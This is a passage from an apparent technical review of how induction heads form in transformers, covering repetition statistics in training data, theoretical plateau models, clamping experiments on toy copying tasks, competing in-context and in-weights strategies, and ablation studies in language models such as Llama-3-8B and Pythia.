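They conclude that the number of tokens per update determines the onset and that the rate of repetition determines the slope. The evidence for the slope is good, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The evidence that repetition doesn't affect the onset is weaker. The correlation of −0.64 suggests an earlier onset with more repetition. It was not statistically significant, but the comparison covered only a few settings and could easily have missed a modest effect.

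Choosing chunks by how much they repeat may also change the subject and style of the training data. Loss masking avoids this problem because it keeps the text the same and only leaves chosen positions out of the training loss.

Induction heads can form abruptly without an abrupt change in the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the window where the heads emerge, which suggests that they build up from many ordinary examples.

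### How often tokens repeat, and how reliably

The share of chunks with a repeated bigram is a coarse measure, because a chunk with one repetition counts as much as a chunk with twenty. Aoyama and colleagues therefore defined two finer measures. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as at an earlier occurrence.

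In the text A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. But the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

To control both measures, the researchers generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of CC-100, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 64. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens, and the second half had the desired frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models on different combinations and found a clear boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that didn't:

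reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On this line, the fitted prefix-matching score of the best head is 0.5. It gives these requirements:

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The transition has some width. At a frequency of 0.1, for example, heads already formed at a reliability of 0.3.

Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency in the fitted formula. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of all tokens begin a repeated bigram, and heads form. Swapping the two values gives the same number of repeated bigrams but no heads. In the second case, many more tokens repeat, but copying the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten. Predicting whether heads will form therefore requires knowing how often copying would be wrong as well as how many repetitions there are.

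The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token chunks of CC-100, the frequency is about 0.17 and the reliability only 0.07, whereas the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30. Adjusting for the artificial repetition, which filled only half of each sequence, lowers the required reliability to about 0.23, still more than three times the actual value. Yet the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on ordinary CC-100 text with 64-token contexts formed induction heads.

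A likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven. A surname may follow the same first name every time, while "the" is followed by a different word almost every time. Reliability also varies widely from chunk to chunk. A model could learn induction from the reliable cases even when the average is low. The artificial text applied the same rates to every token, and the paper leaves open how well that imitates language.

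The last set of experiments used invented bigram statistics instead of natural ones. They varied whether a token affects which token comes next, whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors, and whether token frequencies are uniform, bell-shaped or skewed as in language. These properties mattered mostly near the boundary. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no version of the data produced heads. When they were 0.1 and 0.3 respectively, only data that combined dependence between neighbouring tokens, categories and language-like frequencies produced them. When both were 0.9, every version with dependence between neighbours did.

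Models trained on the versions without dependence between neighbouring tokens never reached a high prefix-matching score. But at the highest repetition, some of these models had heads that promoted the right token, and the models recalled it well. They evidently copied in a way that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect. The authors don't know how, so the result doesn't establish that dependence between neighbours is necessary for inductive copying in general.

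### Why theory predicts a delay with longer contexts

According to the law, the heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer, but the opposite holds in theoretical work on simpler tasks. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer attention-only model that sees N pairs of items and labels and must then give the label of one of the items. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the training time needed for the induction head to form grows in proportion to N².

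Their proof follows three numbers, which represent the output layer, the matching in the second attention layer and the previous-token attention in the first. They emerge in that order:

1. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up a share of about 1/N, so the output layer receives a signal of that size and needs time proportional to N.
2. The second layer can now learn to match the query with the right item. But the first layer still averages over many tokens, so each label's position carries only a faint trace of its item. This adds another factor of 1/N, and the time needed grows as N².
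3. Once the second layer matches correctly, the first layer gets a strong signal to attend to the preceding token, and it soon does.

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that inputs don't overlap, that the query always concerns the last pair and that only these three numbers can change. The same three numbers also came to dominate during training in a less restricted version of the model.

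Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured the delay in ordinary two-layer transformers on a similar recall task. With N pairs and a vocabulary of V tokens, the training time until the models reached 5% accuracy was:

time to emergence = 0.55 · V^0.79 · N^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplied the time by almost five. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because two layers must simultaneously learn to focus on single tokens, and each adds to the delay. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports exponents of 2.58 and 2.12 for the number of associations to keep in context, from two sets of small models. Leaving out the two runs with the heaviest load in the second set lowered its exponent to 1.7. The delay seems roughly quadratic, but the exact exponent is uncertain.

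These results need not contradict the law for language models, because a longer context changes different things in the two settings. In the recall tasks, the loss counts only the answer to the final query, so more pairs add distractors without adding predictions to learn from. The proof by Muşat and colleagues also assumes that every update averages over all possible sequences, so more data per update could not help.

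Because a language model learns from its prediction at every position, doubling the context length doubles the predictions per update and includes more repeated bigrams. Aoyama and colleagues argue that these benefits outweigh the harder search over most of the range they tested, but that the harder search may matter more once the benefits level off. In some of their runs, the onset seemed to come later at the largest contexts, though they caution that they haven't shown why. Under their law, longer contexts still delay formation when it is measured in tokens, but only as C^0.38.

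Repetition shortens the delay. In a simplified model that Zucchet and colleagues analysed, showing the relevant token B times instead of once shortens the initial plateau by about a factor of B, because untrained attention already gives it B times the weight. In their recall task, the ability emerged up to four times as fast when the query's pair was repeated within the context, and up to twice as fast when certain query tokens were repeated more often across the training set. Muşat and colleagues suggest that the burstiness studied by Chan and colleagues can be understood similarly, as shortening the effective context.

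The speed-up seems to conflict with the finding that repetition in natural text changes only the slope, partly because the studies define onset differently. Aoyama and colleagues use the point where the score begins to rise, while Zucchet and colleagues use the point where accuracy crosses a fixed threshold. If two curves start to rise together, the steeper one crosses the threshold first, so a change that affects only the slope under the first definition can look like an earlier onset under the second.

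### When earlier formation helps

With too much repetition, a model can learn the wrong rule. If the query's pair always appears at least twice in the recall task, the model can answer by choosing the most frequent value in the context without looking at the query. Zucchet and colleagues found that heavy repetition kept speeding up progress on the training data but led to poor results on sequences without repetition.

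An early onset doesn't guarantee a better language model either. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the batch size to 64 at a context length of 1,024, the heads formed after fewer updates and the final loss fell. With larger batches, the heads formed slightly earlier still, but the final loss rose again. Because the total was fixed at a billion training tokens, larger batches left fewer updates to learn everything else.

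The benefit of forming the heads early may also be temporary. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares a baseline with models that had already trained on 100 million words of English or on sequences of part-of-speech labels. In a second training run, these models formed induction heads sooner than the baseline. While only they had the heads, their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was up to 30% lower than the baseline's after training on English and up to 17% lower after part-of-speech labels. The gap narrowed as the baseline formed its heads, between about 15 and 30 million words into training, and later shrank to about 4% for English.

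The timing suggests that the early heads produced much of the advantage, though earlier training can also help in other ways. Another group of models had first trained on an artificial language in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but pairs of different types may cross. These models formed induction heads no sooner than the baseline, yet they were about 15% ahead of it before any of the models had induction heads.

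## Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Changing the architecture or the data affects many parts of a network at once. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more selectively by supplying chosen parts of the induction circuit in finished form from the first training step. They let the network learn the rest and compared the loss curves. They call this method clamping and took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen neurons. If the phase change happens because the network has to learn several parts together, supplying enough of them should turn the abrupt drop in loss into a smooth decline.

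### A task that requires copying

Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again as a query. The network had to give the query's label. If letters stand for characters and numbers for labels, the right answer after A 0 B 1 A is 0. The researchers drew new labels for every sequence, so memorising which label went with which character didn't help. The network had to find the matching character in the context and copy its label. In-context learning here means accuracy on an extractive few-shot task, meaning one where the answer always appears in the prompt.

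Most of the experiments used five labels and 50 characters, with one image of each character, which gave 78,400 different training sequences. The transformer had two attention-only layers with eight heads each and vectors of width 64. Only its prediction after the query counted towards the loss.

Accuracy soon reached 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels, and stayed there for a long time. On this plateau the network gave about equal probability to the two labels in the context, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training, so it had learned a general procedure.

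During the drop, heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. Singh and colleagues measured this with a head's "induction strength", the attention from the query to the correct label minus the attention to the wrong one. All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree. Head 3 did so first and ended up strongest.

### Fixing activations while the rest learns

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes for a given input, such as a head's attention pattern or its output. In an ordinary training step, the network computes them in a forward pass from input to output, and backpropagation then finds the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The researchers clamp an activation by overwriting it with a prescribed value on every forward pass. Later layers use that value, and gradients still flow through the rest of the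 computation. For example, if the clamp fixes a head's attention pattern, the head's queries and keys no longer affect its output, but its value and output matrices are still trained.

The prescribed value can depend on the input. It must depend on the input when the clamp makes an induction head attend to the correct label, because that label is in the second position in some sequences and the fourth in others.

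Freezing first-layer weights copied from a trained network tests how well the two layers fit together as well as what the first layer contributes. A previous-token head can write the preceding token into many different directions of the residual stream, and the next layer has to read from the same directions. Which ones a network uses depends on its random starting weights. Singh and colleagues took finished first layers from three training runs and trained a new second layer on top of each. All three contained working previous-token heads, but the second layer learned much faster on the one from the run that began with the same starting weights.

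Another common method is to train a network normally, save snapshots, and replace one part of each snapshot with a perfect version to see how well the other parts work. The researchers also did this, giving every snapshot a perfect induction pattern so that the loss would depend only on copying. The loss still dropped abruptly from one snapshot to the next, because copying in that run had developed alongside unfinished matching, which held it back. When the pattern was perfect from the first training step, copying improved smoothly.

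A gentler intervention changes only how fast part of the circuit learns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes rescaling the gradient on first-layer attention to the previous position while leaving the forward pass unchanged, so this attention pattern can still form but takes longer.

### Why several unfinished parts produce a plateau

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a small model in which the parts multiply. They used three vectors, but three numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Let a, b and c measure how far the network has learned each part, from 0 for absent to 1 for finished. The network needs all three, so its performance depends on their product:

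L = (1 − abc)² / 2

Gradient descent changes each number at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. For a this gives

da/dt = bc (1 − abc)

and the equations for b and c look the same with the letters exchanged. Each part therefore learns at a speed proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, that product is 0.0001 and hardly anything moves.

When all three numbers are exactly zero, all three slopes are zero too, so learning would never start. This is a saddle point, not a minimum, because raising all three numbers by a small amount ε lowers the loss by about ε³. With only two factors, the loss would fall by about ε², which is much larger when ε is small.

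Starting from equal values, the three numbers stay equal. Calling their common value x,

dx/dt = x² (1 − x³) ≈ x² while x is small

which has the solution

1/x(t) = 1/x(0) − t = 100 − t

So x reaches only 0.02 at time 50 and 0.1 at time 90. At time 90 the product is 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. Nearly all the improvement comes in the last few time units before 100. Under the exact equation, the product reaches one half at time 99.

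Now clamp c at its final value of 1. The remaining two numbers follow

dx/dt = x (1 − x²) ≈ x while x is small

so x grows as 0.01 · e^t and comes close to 1 after about ln 100 = 4.6 time units. There is still a delay, but a short one. If b is clamped as well, the equation for the last number is

da/dt = 1 − a, so that 1 − a(t) = 0.99 e^(−t)

and the loss falls fastest at the very beginning, with no plateau at all.

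| Factors still to learn | Early growth rate | Time until the product is ½, from 0.01 | The same, from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x² | 99 | 999 |
| 2 | x | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The shape of a loss curve is a clue to how many parts a network is still learning. An exponential decline from the start suggests one part, and a plateau suggests at least two that depend on each other.

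The same scaling holds in much larger networks. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved that when r layers of a network start at a small scale ε, the time to leave the first plateau doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more. The exponent depends only on the number of layers that start small, however deep the network is.

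Their theorem covers fully connected networks trained with plain gradient descent. Singh and colleagues trained transformers with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients should slow learning less. The product model is therefore useful for predicting the shape of the curves, but unreliable for predicting how many times faster a clamped network will learn.

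### Five steps and three subcircuits

To decide what to clamp, Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The head copies that token's information into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right directions of the residual stream.
4. The second-layer head matches the query to the key.
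5. It copies the value to the output.

In the third step, reading the query and key is part of matching, and reading the value is part of copying. The experiments focused on the circuit through Head 3.

| Supplied in finished form | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steps 1–5 | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Steps 2–5 | Much the same |
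| All of layer 1 | Steps 3–5 | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| All matching, including layer 1 | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching in layer 2 | Closer to exponential |

(The "iterations" are probably training sequences. A run of a million sequences, in batches of 32, contains only about 31,000 weight updates.)

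The first clamp made one first-layer head put all its attention on the preceding token. The phase change was almost unaltered, so learning this attention pattern can't be the only thing that delays it. Giving several heads the same pattern also made little difference, but giving it to all eight slowed learning severely. Some first-layer heads had another role, supplying part of the information that the second layer copies. In the trained network, deleting the five first-layer heads that were not previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 34%, even though the researchers preserved the second layer's attention patterns. So the standard account, in which the first layer only helps the second find the right position, doesn't quite hold in this network.

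Singh and colleagues clamped all of layer 1 by running the second layer twice. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, they first gave the second layer A A 0 B A, in which each label is replaced by the character before it, and recorded where the heads attended. They then applied those attention patterns to the original sequence, so the heads took their values from the original tokens. Smeared keys provide much the same information about the preceding token in a different way. The clamp also makes the third step easier, because the second layer receives the label and the preceding character separately, whereas an ordinary residual stream adds them together. The loss still dropped abruptly despite this help, which is good evidence that steps 3 to 5 contain more than one part.

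Clamping the whole matching operation was simpler. Head 3 put all its attention on the correct label from the start and only had to learn to output that label. The learning curve was smooth, which suggests that copying is a single part of the circuit.

The opposite clamp, for copying, used the head's attention scores for the two labels in the context directly as the output scores for those labels, and gave all other labels a score of minus a billion. The network then only had to attend to the right place, yet a short plateau remained, so matching has more than one part. Adding the layer 1 clamp removed most of this remaining plateau. The copying clamp supplies slightly more than copying, because it also rules out the three labels that are not in the context, which an unclamped network has to learn to do before it can reach the 50% plateau.

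From these curves Singh and colleagues infer three interacting subcircuits:

- Layer 1, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
- Matching, which compares queries with keys in the second layer (the query and key part of step 3, and step 4).
- Copying, which brings the label to the output (the value part of step 3, and step 5).

Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The main results held for five sets of random starting weights.

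The evidence is better for matching and copying than for layer 1, because each of those two was the only thing left to learn in one of the runs, and no clamp left only layer 1. Layer 1's two steps, attending to the previous token and copying it forward, could therefore be separate parts that interact. Calling a curve exponential is also a judgement about its shape, and Singh and colleagues describe the curve for second-layer matching only as "more exponential".

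Theoretical work supports dividing the circuit into three parts. Muşat and colleagues' proof tracks three numbers, the strengths of previous-token attention, matching and the output layer. They also trained their model with only these three free to change. The induction head formed slightly sooner than when all 19 numbers in their description of the model could change, so changes in the other 16 did not speed it up. Singh and colleagues presented their three subcircuits as different from the three strengths in Reddy's model, but Muşat and colleagues match each of Reddy's strengths to one of their own, and their strengths do nearly the same jobs as Singh and colleagues' subcircuits.

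### More classes slow matching, more labels slow copying

Clamping can also show which part of the circuit a change in the data slows down. The phase change came later with more classes of characters and also with more labels, but the full loss curves didn't show whether the two delays had the same cause.

When the network had only matching left to learn, more classes slowed it but more labels did not, and when it had only copying left, the reverse was true. This makes sense, because matching requires telling the characters apart and copying requires producing the right label out of all the possible ones. With only layer 1 clamped, both changes slowed learning, so this distinction appears only when matching and copying are learned separately. The pattern was fairly robust across random starts, although in some, an unclamped network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

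This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that more classes favour learning from the context, because in their data more classes also slowed the rival strategy of memorising. With shuffled labels there is nothing to memorise, so more classes only make the matching harder.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. The delay grew with vocabulary size on the recall task that Zucchet and colleagues studied, but the extra tokens could also have slowed the matching. Five labels are also far fewer than the tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

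### One head is enough, but several learn faster

Singh and colleagues next kept only one of the eight second-layer heads active throughout training, and repeated this for each head from the same starting weights. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, so the extra heads are not necessary for learning, but they speed it up. The phase change came later with one head than with all eight, and adding just one other head to Head 3 brought the loss curve close to that of the full network.

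Each head in the finished network contributes something, but the others can make up for its absence, so switching off one head at a time can hide its contribution. Doing so had almost no effect on accuracy, except for Head 3, whose removal lowered it by about one percentage point. Yet accuracy was about 98% with Head 3 as the only active second-layer head, and about the same with the other seven active and Head 3 switched off. Head 2 alone reached 75%.

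This is a reason for caution about the 2022 evidence, because Olsson and colleagues ablated one head at a time. Such an ablation measures how much a network loses when all the other heads can still compensate, so it can easily miss a head that does the same work as others.

Head 3 learned fastest alone and formed first in the full network, which is consistent with the heads racing to reduce the loss. A race doesn't explain the order of the other heads, since Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. The researchers found mixed evidence on whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Head 3 alone failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads tended to do worse than usual on those same sequences. But once the researchers had made every head's attention perfect, Heads 1 and 5 almost never miscopied the two labels on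 which Head 3 did worst.

The first layer was redundant too. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads well enough to perform better than chance. The best pairing of a first-layer head with a second-layer head reached 90% accuracy when the second layer's values stayed intact.

Language models spread copying across even more heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of what the model gained from seeing a random block of text repeated. Ablating 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads removed 97% of this gain, but with so many heads ablated, the result is weak evidence about which ones the copying depends on.

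The heads that perform induction also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three language models with about one billion parameters each. Induction appeared early in these models and continued, but some of the dominant heads stopped performing it and others took over. An intervention on particular heads may therefore provide little evidence about induction if it is made at a different point in training.

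### What supplying a part can and cannot show

If supplying a finished part of the circuit speeds up learning, then forming that part was taking up training time, but this doesn't mean the part is irreplaceable. In the product model, fixing any one factor shortens the plateau, and the model doesn't allow one factor to be substituted for by something else.

Attention to the correct label is the usual solution to this task, but not the only possible one. In a variation on the matching clamp, Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend to the wrong label at all times and left the other heads free. The network still learned the task, and its loss again fell exponentially. It copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one. Such "anti-induction" heads sometimes formed without any clamp when there were only two labels in total. They didn't form with more labels,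 perhaps because imperfect versions worked less well across different pairs of labels.

The part of the circuit that limits learning speed also depends on the task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The model learned sooner when attention on the relevant positions was multiplied by ten from the start, and much later when it was multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5. Supplying the finished attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but supplying the finished MLP, or the finished embeddings and output layer, did not. On the character task, by contrast, supplying copying, which belongs to the output side of the circuit, shortened the plateau a great deal.

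A related test on language models doesn't change training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts. They found the first saved snapshot that completed a repeated pattern correctly and copied the attention patterns of 16 of its heads into the snapshot before it. The earlier snapshot could then largely do the task too, so it had lacked only the right attention patterns. The 16 heads included previous-token heads and heads that attended to the token to be copied.

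The result is less general than it sounds, because the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they tested. Neighbouring snapshots are also at most 1,000 training steps apart. If a model has to learn copying first, as in the proof by Muşat and colleagues, it may have spent a long time doing so before the earlier snapshot, which the test would not detect.

The clamping experiments cover all of training, but only for a toy problem with five positions and two candidate answers, which a network could learn on a laptop in about seven minutes. A language model has to search thousands of positions and has many other ways of lowering its loss. With shuffled labels, copying from the context was the only general way to do well, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when a network has another option.

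### Strategies that compete and share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar architecture, and each sequence again had two labelled characters and a query. This time every character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or remember it. There were 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each.

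The researchers swapped the two labels in some test sequences to tell the strategies apart. A network that copies from the context then follows the swap, while one that relies on memory gives the old label. Copying appeared first and dominated for a while. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and after that copying disappeared.

The strategy that replaced it differed from ordinary memorising because the network used what it remembered about a character only to choose between the two labels in the context. If the correct label was not one of them, the network almost never produced it. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, referred to here as "the hybrid".

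Copying and the hybrid use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and bring it to the output. When the network copies from the context, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the character before it, but under the hybrid they attend from the label to itself. The researchers confirmed that the difference is in the first layer by exchanging layers between snapshots of the same run. When they put the final second layer into earlier snapshots from after the initial plateau and kept the first layer, the behaviour hardly changed.

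Sharing parts helped copying appear. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that only copying could work, a network with this many classes stayed on a long plateau. When they gave it the finished second layer and output layer from the earlier run, it quickly learned to copy, even though that run had ended with the hybrid. Copying thus emerged more easily on data that allowed a second strategy than on data that allowed only copying.

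One objection is that the borrowed layer had supported copying earlier in its own training. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on data where only the hybrid could work, and borrowed its second layer at different points in training. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences let a new network learn to copy. Earlier and later layers did not, the later ones probably because they had become too specialised. These experiments freeze weights instead of clamping activations, so the fit between borrowed layers and starting weights may have affected the speed of learning. Still, the narrow range of layers that worked shows that the stage of training matters.

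The researchers also continued training the hybrid-only network on data that allowed both strategies. Copying appeared and later faded when training resumed from early snapshots, but never appeared when it resumed from late ones. In-context learning on this few-shot task therefore benefits from a partly formed hybrid strategy, but a fully formed one prevents it from emerging.

Two more interventions come closer to blocking the induction circuit. The first prevented every first-layer head from attending to the previous token throughout training. Copying never emerged, but the hybrid developed much as usual. So this small model needed previous-token attention for in-context learning, but it didn't need to go through in-context learning to reach its final strategy.

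The second intervention targeted three first-layer heads that supplied the previous-token information in an ordinary run. Removing them from snapshots taken while copying was strong reduced few-shot accuracy to chance. But when Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads off throughout, copying emerged only slightly later. The ablation identified the heads the trained network was using, but the network could also learn to copy without them.

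Singh and colleagues extended their product model to describe the competition. With numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + α (ad)²

Here b and c are the shared second-layer parts, a is the first-layer part for copying, and d is the first-layer part for the hybrid. The first bracket is the error of copying plus a small handicap μ, and the next factor is the error of the hybrid. The last term penalises having both first-layer parts. In the simulations d was a vector with 160 entries and the others had 20, which made the hybrid slower to learn. Copying formed first and helped to train b and c. The hybrid formed later, and because only it could bring the loss to zero, a shrank back to zero.

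Singh and colleagues' networks didn't stay with the strategy that took an early lead. This differs from the simple race described in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, where a network quickly learns which of its circuits to rely on. In that race, a small early lead can decide which circuit wins, even if the other would eventually predict better.

They also predicted from their model that without the handicap (μ = 0), the faster strategy would form and remain. Copying was at a disadvantage in the original data because the query and the matching character in the context were usually different drawings, which are harder to match. When the researchers used the same drawing for both, copying persisted. They got a similar result with 12-layer models that had MLPs and were given eight labelled examples per sequence. In these models, copying had not fully faded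 by the end of training even with different drawings, but it showed no sign of declining with identical ones.

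## Stronger induction heads without better few-shot performance

The small networks in the clamping experiments could often find the answer only by copying from the context. Few-shot prompts for language models vary much more, and studies that ablated induction heads in trained language models have produced conflicting results on how much few-shot performance depends on these heads. Another way to test this is to strengthen the heads during training by giving the model extra practice at copying. If few-shot performance depends on the heads, it should improve.

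### Removing the heads from finished models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with those heads' average outputs on unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

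In one task, the prompt showed ten sequences of four letters. The label was "Foo" if two letters alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. The model then had to label another sequence. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| 1%, random | 85.9% |
| 1%, induction | 59.7% |
| 3%, random | 79.7% |
| 3%, induction | 51.5% |

Without examples, the model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Ablating about ten induction heads lowered its score with examples by 31.6 percentage points, roughly three quarters of what the examples had added. This was the largest drop from a 1% ablation in any of the pattern tasks. InternLM2-20B lost 14.7 points on the same task.

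Induction heads also mattered for ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, ablating 1% of its heads, all of them induction heads, removed 63.8% of the benefit of ten examples. Ablating the same number of random heads removed 11.8%.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. On the alternating letters, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, almost as much as ablating those heads did. Most of these heads' contribution to the task therefore depended on this attention pattern.

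*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. If a prompt's examples pair countries with their capitals, function-vector heads write a vector for that task into the residual stream. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it name a capital.

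To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a test that Todd and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They shuffled the outputs among the examples, so that France might be paired with Tokyo, and then replaced one head's output with its average on correct prompts for the same task. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the right answer y:

function-vector score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

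In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. In the other five, the two top-2% groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

This correlation affected the ablation results. On 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but less than ablating function-vector heads. But when Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy a lot. The two kinds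 of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast in models with about 3 billion parameters, and their loss curves help to explain it. After the first few tokens, the damage from ablating function-vector heads largely levelled off, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing along the text. The token-loss difference therefore mostly reflects the effect of induction heads.

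Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because they selected these heads by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks, but selecting heads by their effect is still likely to pick out ones that matter more for few-shot performance.

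Model size can't explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, whose models were larger. Some of the heads they ablated may also have been function-vector heads. Blocking attention doesn't rule this out, because the block hid the example labels, which function-vector heads presumably also need.

The tasks differed too. Crosbie and Shutova used extractive tasks, in which every possible answer was a label already in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt say their target outputs do not appear in the prompt, and some of their tasks were abstractive, meaning the model must produce an answer it can't copy. Induction heads may be essential for looking up an arbitrary label such as "Foo" but still contribute little to translating a word.

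### Heads that change their role

A finished model may also depend less on induction heads than it did earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction scores jumped around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction scores, so the early gains may have come from induction heads.

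Many of the final function-vector heads started with induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every function-vector head needs to pass through an induction stage.

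They also consider whether these heads perform several functions at once, so that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely, since ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. They propose testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training, which loss masking comes close to doing.

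The June 2026 study *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* measured how much the set of induction heads changed during training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the token to be copied at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline position. Of the heads that qualified either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third qualified at both times. In OLMo 1B this was because new heads joined, but in the other two models some early heads also dropped out. In OLMoE's two strongest early heads, the ratio to baseline attention fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1.

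Of the heads that dropped out, three in Pythia became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Ablating these heads lowered copying accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed but had no effect on it at the end of training. One head in OLMoE began attending to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after that occurrence. Ablating it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop on a test where final accuracy was only about 4 to 5%.

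The OLMoE head could be part of an alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of in GPT-2. That circuit starts by finding the previous copy of the current token, so a head in it can contribute to inductive copying without a high prefix-matching score.

Both studies included Pythia 1B, yet one found induction heads turning into function-vector heads and the other found them turning into sinks. These findings may be compatible. The second study classified heads by their attention on random tokens, which contain no task for a function-vector head to represent, so such a head might well be classified as a sink. The study also had only one training run per model, and the heads that change role probably vary from run to run.

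### Mixing copies into the training text

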